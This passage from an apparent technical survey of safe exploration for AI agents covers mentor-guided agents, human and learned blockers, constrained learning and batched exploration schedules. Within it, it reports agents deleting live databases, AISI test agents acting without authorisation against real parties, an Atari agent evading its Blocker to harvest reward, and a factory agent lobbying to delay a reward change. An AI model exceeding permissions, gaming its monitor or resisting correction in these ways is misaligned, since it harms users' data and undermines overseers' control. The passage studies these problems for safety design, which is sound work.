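Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that danger by making the agent plan for the worst. The agent collects its world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

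If the robot at the lever gives 99 per cent probability to a model in which the lever is safe and 1 per cent to one in which it is fatal, whether it pulls the lever depends on β. At β = 0.95 the first model alone is enough, so the robot pulls. At β = 0.995 it has to keep both models, so the lever's worst case is 0 and the robot stays with the safe action. It can still hand control to its mentor, and does so when a plausible guess about the mentor and the world predicts clearly more reward than the robot's own worst case. If the mentor pulls the lever and nothing bad happens, the robot has learned that the lever is safe.

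This agent also matches its mentor in the limit and asks with a probability that goes to zero. In addition, it probably never becomes the first to cause an unprecedented event. For any event E that the agent's class of models can detect, the probability that it respects the precedent for its whole life is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world. The constant c is the relative weight of a twin world that behaves identically until E happens and then pays nothing forever. Until E happens, no observation can count against the twin, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999999.

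The designer doesn't have to describe or even think of E. If no house has ever burned down in the agent's experience, the agent avoids burning one down even though its reward ignores houses. The mentor must be someone who wouldn't cause the disaster, but doesn't have to recognise one in the making. The person beside the kill switch in the Work-Play-Dream proposal has a harder job, because they have to see the danger in time. But the agent also avoids unprecedented good events, and its calculations are intractable in a rich class of models. Cohen and Hutter also give no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

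Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give such a bound with a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. An agent used to good rewards then believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying something new. If the robot believes that a bad lever would give a reward of −L forever, it pulls only when q is below 0.4 / (1 + L). For L = 100, that lowers the limit on q from 0.4 to about 0.004.

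A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or less. The agent also lets a mentor act at random times to learn from it. The agent's prospects come close to those of the best mentor from the same position at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. If L is at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C, the agent is never the first to trigger an event that a program of K bits can recognise. Each extra bit in the program therefore doubles the L required, which makes the agent more timid.

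The agent's need for mentors vanishes over time, but slowly. At step t, the schedule in the proof starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The table shows the results for γ = 0.99, excluding times when a mentor takes over for safety.

| Step reached | Chance of starting a spell | Length of spell | Share of time under a mentor |
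|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |

No computer can run the exact agent. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without its own restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. A mentor who takes over also has to deal with whatever situation the agent has created. For example, someone who would never carry boiling oil across a kitchen may not know what to do if the agent hands over control halfway across.

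### Working out what an adviser would never do

The agents above aim to match their mentors from whatever situation they are in. Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy from the beginning, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts against the agent. In return, Kosoy requires more of the adviser, who must never enter a trap and must always have at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

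The agent acts alone only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it still takes seriously. Otherwise it delegates the step to the adviser. In the lever example, if the adviser pulls the lever even once, that proves it is safe. If the adviser never pulls it, the agent gradually concludes that it is fatal. An adviser who pulls a safe lever 20 per cent of the time has about a 1 per cent chance of leaving it alone 20 times in a row, so 20 delegations without a pull are nearly conclusive. If the adviser pulls a safe lever only 1 per cent of the time, the agent needs about 440 delegations for the same confidence.

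If the horizon becomes 100 times longer, Kosoy's bound on regret grows about 32-fold and the number of delegations about threefold. Kosoy's agent needs to ask far less often than the handcuffed agent, but the proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. The agent also relies completely on the adviser. If the adviser makes one fatal mistake that the agent's hypotheses don't allow for, the guarantee no longer applies.

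### When no situation occurs twice

A real agent rarely meets the exact same situation twice, so it has to judge which earlier advice still applies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. For example, what a doctor recommends for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot. Formally, using the advice for situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two, where L is here a constant that measures how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations grow less similar.

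The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at all of them, so a low average risk isn't enough.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, with the right action in each chosen independently. Advice about one section therefore doesn't help with the others, and the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks accumulate over a long run.

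Stronger guarantees are possible if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn when nothing is at stake. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the most similar past case in which the mentor did the same. If that case is close enough, the agent takes the predicted action; otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. As the run gets longer, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's go to zero.

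*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and the agent's average loss relative to the mentor goes to zero without any resets. If the agent fell into a trap that the mentor avoids, its loss would grow at every later step. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor.

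The number of questions the agent asks depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1, 530,000 if n is 10 and 930,000 if n is 100. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build.

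All these agents ask for help when they are unsure, which can happen at any time, but a Work-Play-Dream schedule provides a supervisor only at set times. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when its input looks unfamiliar. This works only where doing nothing is safe. A booking assistant can leave a strange request until the morning, but a robot already carrying a pan of hot oil has to put it down somewhere.

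## Supervising exploration in practice

Under the Work-Play-Dream proposal, a person watches the agent while it plays and can stop it at any moment. Steunebrink and colleagues want users to disconnect the agent when nobody can watch it. This may be enough for a slow robot, but software can do damage before anyone reacts. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's files at about 466 a second. At that rate, a supervisor who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost more than 4,600 files. Designers therefore also need safeguards that work when nobody is paying attention.

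*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this the problem of safe exploration. In its example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. An epsilon-greedy robot does not distinguish between the two, and an optimistic robot may favor the outlet because it has never tried it. Following one plan for a long time can be worse than moving at random, because a robot that heads steadily for the outlet will reach it.

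Often a little prior knowledge is enough to explore safely. As Amodei and colleagues put it, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a tiger. Programmers can also hard-code the knowledge, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

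### Explore where mistakes are cheap

The safest place to explore is a simulation or an isolated copy of the real system, like the island where language-model agents threw rocks and cubes for 30 hours. But an agent can learn some things only in the real world. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that people are especially hard to simulate, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent learn about dangers in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world.

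The copy also has to be properly isolated. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI (2026) later reported that the agents caused no real-world harm.

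If every run had the same 8 per cent chance of going wrong, a designer who tried the exercise ten times would have a more than 40 per cent chance of seeing no problem. A few clean trials are therefore weak evidence that an environment is safe. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of runs, and redesigned tests and environments. The institute's principle is now that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

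An agent may also mistake the real system for the copy. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after confusing it with the test one. Backups restored only part of the data. A warning label on the live database might have helped, but giving the agent only passwords for the test database would have made the mistake harmless.

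### Limit what the agent can reach and spend

Antipov's lesson about unlimited permissions also applies to an incident from April 2026, when an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). Nobody could have read the commands and objected in that time, but an agent without permission to delete anything would have had to stop and ask.

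The rate of such accidents is hard to estimate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but calculating a rate would also require the number of agents that worked safely. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent was at fault. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The broadcaster's programme director blamed human error and a backup that didn't work, and denied that an agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, notes that this doesn't rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the production team has to re-edit the season from scratch.

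These cases are better evidence about permissions and backups than about curiosity, because an agent doing an ordinary job can delete a database too. An exploring agent will try more unfamiliar commands, so it needs at least the same limits.

A spending limit should apply to the whole session. If a booking assistant may spend up to £50 per purchase while it explores, 100 purchases can cost £5,000. A prepaid card with £200 on it limits the direct loss to £200, however many purchases the assistant makes. But a spending limit doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as cancelling a customer's only flight home.

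The number of permissions an agent has is also a poor guide to the harm it could do. Amodei and colleagues discuss "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. They also suggest keeping an agent out of positions where an accident would be serious. For example, a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

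### Put a price on harm

Within those limits, training can teach an agent to keep harm below a chosen level. In constrained reinforcement learning, each step t has a cost cₜ as well as a reward rₜ, and the agent looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where γ is the discount factor and d is the budget for harm. A common method charges the agent a price λ for each unit of cost. The agent then maximises E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λcₜ)], and after each batch of experience the training program adjusts the price by

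λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is the harm in that batch and η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it does less harm than the budget allows.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points an hour when it rushes and breaks a plate every two hours on average. When it is careful, it earns 6 points an hour and breaks a plate every ten hours. Its owner will accept one broken plate every five hours. Ignoring discounting, the robot should rush a quarter of the time, which earns 7 points an hour and just meets the owner's limit. If each broken plate instead deducted 10 points, rushing and taking care would both net 5 points an hour.

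It takes time for λ to reach 10. If λ starts at 0 and the program updates it every hour with η = 1, it rises by 0.3 an hour while the robot rushes. The robot therefore rushes for about 33 hours and breaks about 17 plates, when the budget would have allowed 7. An owner can replace plates, but the same procedure would be unacceptable if the accidents were house fires.

Average cost also hides rare disasters. One policy might break a £5 plate in one run in ten, while another destroys a £5,000 kitchen in one run in 10,000. Both cost 50 pence a run on average. A designer can distinguish them by limiting the probability of a very large loss, one of several risk-sensitive criteria that Amodei and colleagues list. But the agent would need about 10,000 runs to see the kitchen destroyed once, so someone has to warn it beforehand.

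Amodei and colleagues asked for test environments with dangers that would catch a careless agent but that a clever one could predict. They wanted a varied set because agents might otherwise learn the peculiarities of a few tests. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, simulated robots travel to goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. The usual limit is 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. Safety-Gymnasium, a larger successor from 2023, was still a standard test in 2025. That year, researchers also began to apply constrained learning to robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

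Such benchmarks are useful for comparing how well agents limit frequent, minor harm. An agent can meet the budget in Safety Gym while entering hazards in every episode, so a good score is little evidence that it would avoid a single irreversible accident.

### Make mistakes reversible

A reset turns a permanent mistake into a temporary one. If a document store saves a snapshot every hour, an agent that accidentally deletes data loses at most an hour's work, provided it can't delete the snapshots and restoring from them works. The Swedish production company apparently discovered too late that its backup didn't work. A designer should restore the system from a snapshot before the first play session and compare the result with the original.

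A reset restores only what is in the snapshot, so it can't recall a sent email. For anything outside the snapshot, the agent needs a way to recover before the harm happens.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a small drone. Far above the ground, it can try almost any manoeuvre, even a dive, as long as a trusted policy still has time to rescue it. Suppose it is falling at 10 metres a second and can slow down by 5 metres a second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. An automatic fallback that takes half a second to react needs another 5 metres, so it must take over at least 15 metres above the ground. A human pilot who takes two seconds to react must take over at least 30 metres up, so the automatic fallback lets the drone explore 15 metres lower.

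A fallback has to suit the agent's situation. A robot that switches off while carrying a heavy box will drop it. A designer should therefore choose a fallback for each kind of activity, and keep the agent out of any activity that has none.

### Training a machine to say no

Some harmful actions will get past all of this, so a person may need to check actions before they take effect. Saunders and colleagues tested whether a person could do this checking for a few hours and then hand the job to a program. They used three Atari games and chose which events counted as catastrophes.

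In the first phase, a person watched a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Two of the researchers acted as supervisors. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the chosen action whether the person would have intervened. They set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe. The Blocker then supervised the agent at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

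| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without supervision, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, it learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without causing any, but in Road Runner it still died about once every 10,000 frames.

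Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could gain by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably included few examples from that part of the screen. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the data and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

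The agent got round the Blocker by trial and error, without needing to understand it. It earned the most reward from the ways of dying that the Blocker missed. Rewarding novelty in a play session also pushes the agent towards the Blocker's mistakes, because the Blocker is least reliable in situations missing from its training data.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties could replace the Blocker. After the human phase, they let one Pong agent cause catastrophes but penalized it for each one. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game, but the agent never completely stopped causing catastrophes.

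An agent with a Blocker still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games after it had mastered Pong, because it forgot what it had learned. When it was made to always choose its preferred action, which ruled out randomness as the cause, it made about eight attempts per 100 games. With learning also turned off, it made none. During learning, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent whose weights change every night would therefore need its blocker permanently, even after months of good behaviour.

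### The hours of human labour

The cost of training a blocker depends mainly on how rare the danger is. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours.

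An agent that rarely attempts anything dangerous gives its supervisor few examples of danger. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the supervisor had started then, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous supervision. For Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated that teaching a blocker about every ledge would take at least a year. They concluded that their method wouldn't scale to more complicated worlds.

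They suggested several ways to save time. An agent could seek out catastrophes in simulation, so that the blocker gets its examples sooner. The supervisor could take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it is about to enter a new room. If the agent can safely wait, a program could hold any unfamiliar action until a person has time to judge it. The last two ideas resemble the help-seeking agents with mathematical guarantees, and they too depend on recognising what is unfamiliar.

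### From video games to robot arms

Since 2017, researchers have moved human intervention from games to physical robots, where they often use it to speed up learning as well as to prevent damage. *Res-HIL* (2026) surveys this work. In HIL-SERL, an influential system for training robot arms, a person takes over when the robot does something unsafe or gets stuck, and the robot learns from both the corrections and its own attempts. Robots can now learn tasks such as industrial assembly this way.

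Some of the newest systems also automate the decision to intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested a program that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and guides it back to a more promising position. On five tasks with a real robot arm, people intervened 57 per cent less often than with HIL-SERL, and average success rose by 8.6 per cent. A later version, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the intervening program alongside the robot's own policy and keeps a person as a backup.

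Neither result shows that the robot did less damage. *UniIntervene* mainly reports how often the robot succeeds and how often a person intervenes, and interventions also become less frequent when a supervisor overlooks dangers. To judge a play session, a designer would need to count accidents and near misses separately.

Human supervisors are also inconsistent. One person may take over as soon as a gripper starts to slip, while another waits to see whether the robot recovers. *GAINS* (2026) has the robot estimate a range of possible values for an action instead of a single number, so that conflicting interventions show up as uncertainty. The robot then has less reason to treat every takeover as proof that it made a mistake.

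### An agent that would rather not be stopped

Some systems count each intervention as a negative reward. This can teach a robot to avoid whatever worried its supervisor, but it also rewards the robot for being dangerous where the supervisor can't see. An agent that can predict people's behaviour might also try to influence the supervisor.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates this with a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People plan to change the reward for a petrol car to −2 points after the agent's sixth step. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. If one round of lobbying delays the change by one step, the agent gives up 2 points to gain about 10, so it lobbies, and if lobbying is powerful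 enough, the change never happens.

Holtman removes the incentive by compensating the agent. When people change the rewards, the agent receives a one-off payment of

V_old − V_new,

the total it could have expected under the old rewards minus the total it can expect under the new ones. The agent then expects the same total whether or not the change happens, and in the simulation it never lobbies, however powerful lobbying is. The same method works for a command to switch off.

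The proof requires a correct model of the world and a well-protected switch. Holtman lists ways the protection could still fail. For instance, the agent might take the switch apart for its parts, or build a second agent without one. Holtman therefore treats the method as one of several independent layers of safety. Today's language-model agents don't calculate V explicitly, so a developer can't simply add the compensating reward to them. Keeping the switch on a separate machine that the agent can't reach is cruder, but it works with any agent.

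### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate blocker can overwhelm the person behind it. Suppose one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, and the blocker catches 95 per cent of these but also stops 1 per cent of harmless actions. Over a million actions, the expected results are:

| | Blocker raises an alarm | Blocker lets the action through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
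| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only one alarm in 106 is real. If a person takes 30 seconds to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours to check all million actions. But five catastrophes still happen, and the chance of getting through the whole million without one is less than 1 per cent.

Lowering the blocker's threshold catches more catastrophes but also raises more false alarms, which cost money to check. Suppose it raises the share of catastrophes caught to 99 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent. The blocker then misses one catastrophe instead of five, and the supervisor has about 90,000 more alarms to check. At £30 an hour, each check costs 25 pence, so the change costs about £22,500 and prevents four catastrophes. The change is worthwhile if a catastrophe costs more than about £5,600, assuming the supervisor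 judges every alarm correctly.

For a 99 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the million actions, the blocker would have to catch 99.99 per cent of the dangerous ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, it would have to catch every dangerous action in a test with about 30,000 independent examples, compared with the 120 examples that the Pong Blocker learned from.

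A second blocker can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two such blockers that each miss 5 per cent of catastrophes would together miss only 0.25 per cent. But if the designer trains both on the same examples, they may have the same blind spots and together still miss nearly 5 per cent. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a common model from accident research, in which each layer of safety is a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes move over time, and an accident happens when they line up. A blocker that reads the agent's commands and a spending limit at the bank are less likely to miss the same catastrophes than two blockers of the same kind.

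### Tired supervisors

The calculation assumes that the hundredth false alarm gets as careful a check as the first, but people are bad at staying that careful. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

The problem gets worse when agents rarely attempt catastrophic actions. Suppose ten agents each take 600 actions an hour for eight hours a day, and only one action in a million is catastrophic. With the original blocker, the supervisor sees about 480 alarms a day, but a real one only about every 22 working days. Between real alarms, the supervisor approves more than 10,000 harmless actions, so approving everything would seem efficient.

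Williams and Yampolskiy cite accident research that found this pattern in whole organisations. A good safety record makes people complacent, and daily practice drifts from the written procedure, often because people are trying to work more efficiently. The drift may do no harm until something unusual happens and nobody is ready for it. A designer can counter this by planting known dangers among the alarms, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the supervisor gets five planted alarms a day and misses one in five, the designer has a measure of the supervisor's attention and a reason to shorten the shift.

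The number of agents also matters. Each of these agents causes about six alarms an hour, and a check takes 30 seconds, so one agent takes up three minutes of the supervisor's time per hour. Twenty agents would take up all of it, but alarms start to queue with far fewer agents because they arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random, an alarm waits about 15 seconds on average with 10 agents and more than two minutes with 18. Each agent has to be able to pause safely during that time.

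A designer can reduce the supervisor's load by letting fewer agents play at once, or by grouping similar requests for a single decision. But a supervisor who approves a group may overlook a dangerous request in it, so the designer should group requests by their consequences as well as their wording. For example, deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer's contract may need almost the same command.

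Developers can also have a language model do the first check, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Harm that shows only later

A supervisor can stop only what looks dangerous at the time. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, such as a paddle entering the forbidden zone. They note that in other failures, such as losing a point in Pong, the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and a supervisor would need skill at the game to spot it. Their results therefore give little reason to expect a blocker to prevent delayed harm.

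Suppose a booking assistant, playing on a copy of the booking system, discovers that a form is easier to complete without passengers' middle names. The copy accepts the form, the supervisor sees nothing wrong, and the assistant adopts the shortcut at work. The first complaint comes from an airport 30 days later. At 40 bookings a day, 1,200 bookings have the fault by then. If the designer had limited the shortcut to 1 per cent of bookings during the first month, about 12 bookings would have had the fault.

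Delays can also make harmful actions reversible. A file store can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a payment system can hold an unusual order overnight. The delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice the mistake. An overnight hold may give people time to catch a duplicate order, but not a misspelled name on a plane ticket that nobody checks until the day of the flight.

Small steps can add up to serious harm even if each one is acceptable. A blocker that checks each purchase separately may allow 200 purchases of £10 even though it would stop a single purchase of £2,000. The supervisor should therefore check totals and what has changed since the session began, as well as individual actions.

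Disconnecting the agent at the end of a play session doesn't stop what it has already started. A robot may have left a tap running, and a software agent may have scheduled a job for midnight or sent a request that someone will answer in the morning. Before going home, the supervisor needs a list of everything still in progress and should cancel anything nobody will be there to watch.

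## Dividing time between the phases

Fixed hours for play make supervision possible, but they also force the agent to explore in blocks. A play session ends when the supervisor goes home, whether or not the agent has learned what it needed to. An agent that could experiment at any moment might learn the same things more efficiently.

### The cost of exploring in a block

Garivier and colleagues proved that separating the phases doubles long-run regret when there are two options and the gap Δ between them is unknown. An interleaving agent avoids this doubling because it also learns while exploiting. Suppose payoffs have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and the run lasts n steps. The interleaving agent uses the better option most of the time, so it soon has an almost exact estimate of that option's average. It then needs to try the other option only about 2 ln n / Δ² times to rule out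 that bad luck has made the other option look worse by Δ than it is.

An agent that tries both options equally and then stops exploring is unsure of both averages. If the true averages differ by Δ, the agent would be misled if the worse option looked Δ/2 too good and the better one Δ/2 too bad. These two errors together are more likely than a single error of Δ, and ruling them out over n steps takes about 4 ln n / Δ² tries of each option. For Δ = 0.1 and a million steps, the agent tries the worse option about 5,500 times, compared with 2,800 if it were unsure of only one average.

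Fixing the length of the block in advance increases regret further. If the agent knows Δ, stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough gives a quarter of the long-run regret of the best fixed length, and full interleaving gives an eighth. If it doesn't know Δ, no fixed length works well. So a play session should end when the evidence is strong enough, and the supervisor's timetable should only set the latest finishing time.

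These bounds assume that the agent alternates between the options while it explores. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the bounds and explains why this assumption is necessary. Without it, an agent could follow a rule like UCB forever, count the whole run as exploration and never commit to one option.

The penalty is often smaller than a factor of two. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues with a gap of 0.2, explore-then-commit did very well on short runs and began to lose only when nΔ² was much larger than 10. For a gap of 0.1, that means well over 1,000 steps. The penalty can also shrink when there are more options. If one of K options is best and the rest are equally bad, the long-run penalty is a factor of at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1), which is 2 for two options but only 1.1 for 101. If two options are nearly equal and far better than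 the rest, Garivier and colleagues expect the factor to stay near 2.

A second block of exploration can remove the penalty entirely. In *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the agent tries both options and then uses the apparent winner for a long time. It then tries only the option it rejected, and finally commits to whichever is better. By the second trial, it knows the apparent winner's average so well that nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the other option. The method's long-run regret equals that of the best interleaved policies. For two options, a version that checks its results only a constant number of times, however long the run, does equally well.

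This is close to alternating work and play. Work gives a booking assistant a precise record of how well its usual website performs, so the next play session only needs to test the websites it stopped using. The results from work and play have to be comparable, though. If the copy of the booking system tolerates more errors than the real one, the assistant should also test its usual website on the copy a few times.

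### How often to revise the policy

An agent that learns from its log only at night can't react to the morning's results in the afternoon. Researchers study this restriction as the batched bandit problem, in which results can change the agent's policy only between batches of steps. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) uses clinical trials as its motivating example, since doctors treat a group of patients at the same time and wait months for the results. The paper's policy gives two treatments equally often within a batch. If a statistical test then finds a clear winner, all later patients get it. In the last batch, everyone gets the treatment that looks better, because results from further comparison would come too late to use.

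With M batches of well-chosen lengths, the worst-case regret grows as n^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), apart from constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this gives:

| Number of batches | Exponent of n | Approximate regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| One per step | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Most of the improvement comes with the third batch, and by the fifth the difference is smaller than the factors the table leaves out.

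Each batch has to be longer than the last. With three batches, the agent should look at its results after roughly 2,700 steps and again after 139,000. If the gap between the options is 0.1, trying both equally in the first batch loses about 135 in expected reward. With three equal batches, the agent would try both options equally for 333,000 steps before looking at its results, and would lose about 16,700. A new agent therefore needs its first consolidation phase early, and can go longer between later ones as its experience grows.

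Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations with a gap of 0.1. With Gaussian noise and runs of 10,000 to 40,000 steps, a policy with five growing batches had lower regret than UCB2, a standard algorithm that used about 50 batches. UCB2 usually had lower regret in the other simulations, but it is impractical when results take a long time to arrive. In a study that measures outcomes after six months, UCB2 could take 28 years, compared with 18 months for a batched policy.

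*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to many options and finds that the number of batches an agent needs grows only as log log n. It also finds that letting the agent choose the length of each batch based on its results so far does essentially no better, in the worst case, than the best timetable fixed in advance. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for problems in which similar options have similar payoffs. A fixed timetable also lets human supervisors know their hours in advance. Where the best option depends on the user, *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds that batching unavoidably worsens performance only when there are fewer than about log log n batches.

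An agent can manage with few batches only if it can remember what it learned about every option. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent with K options and W bits of memory between batches needs at least on the order of K/W batches to keep its regret near the minimum. The paper's algorithm records the best option so far and compares it with one block of challengers at a time. An assistant with 1,000 websites to judge and room for notes on 50 needs at least on the order of 20 batches, however long each batch lasts.

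A designer may also have no control over when the phases end, as in a household where the robot dreams whenever the family goes out. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, studied this case. They measure the difficulty of a schedule by

α = the largest value of (length of a batch) / (number of steps before it),

where the first batch counts as if one step came before it. With N options, their algorithm's worst-case regret grows at most in proportion to √(αnN), apart from logarithms. Suppose an assistant's first revisions come quickly, but after 1,000 bookings it has to wait for another 100,000. Then α is 100, and the bound is ten times what it would be if α were 1. The same wait after a million bookings has a ratio of 0.1 and would hardly matter.

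These calculations don't include harm to users. A designer may accept separate phases, even where they double the regret, to keep failed experiments away from users. The results also come from bandit problems, where every moment is equally good for exploring.

### Good and bad moments to explore

An agent that moves through a world has better and worse moments to explore. A robot at the end of an unfamiliar corridor can learn things there that it can't learn beside its charger. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) tested how much this timing matters in seven Atari games.

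Pîslar and colleagues classified schedules by granularity, which is how long an uninterrupted period of exploration lasts. An epsilon-greedy agent decides whether to explore at every step, so most of its exploratory periods last one step. Other agents explore throughout training and exploit only during testing. An agent can also alternate between whole games of exploration and whole games of exploitation, which resembles the Work-Play-Dream schedule. Pîslar and colleagues focused on exploratory periods longer than one step but shorter than a game, which few researchers had studied.

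Such an agent needs a trigger to start exploring. A blind trigger ignores the agent's situation. It may start a period after every 100 ordinary steps, or at random with a probability of 1 per cent per step. An informed trigger responds to a sign of uncertainty. The main one in the study is the value-promise discrepancy,

D = | V(sₜ₋ₖ) − G − γᵏ · V(sₜ) |,

where V(sₜ₋ₖ) is the total reward the agent expected k steps ago, G is the discounted reward it has collected since then, and γᵏ · V(sₜ) is the reward it still expects, discounted back to the earlier moment. Suppose the agent expected 10 points, has collected 2 and now expects 3 more. Ignoring discounting, D is 5. Half of the expected reward has disappeared, which suggests that the agent doesn't yet understand this part of the game.

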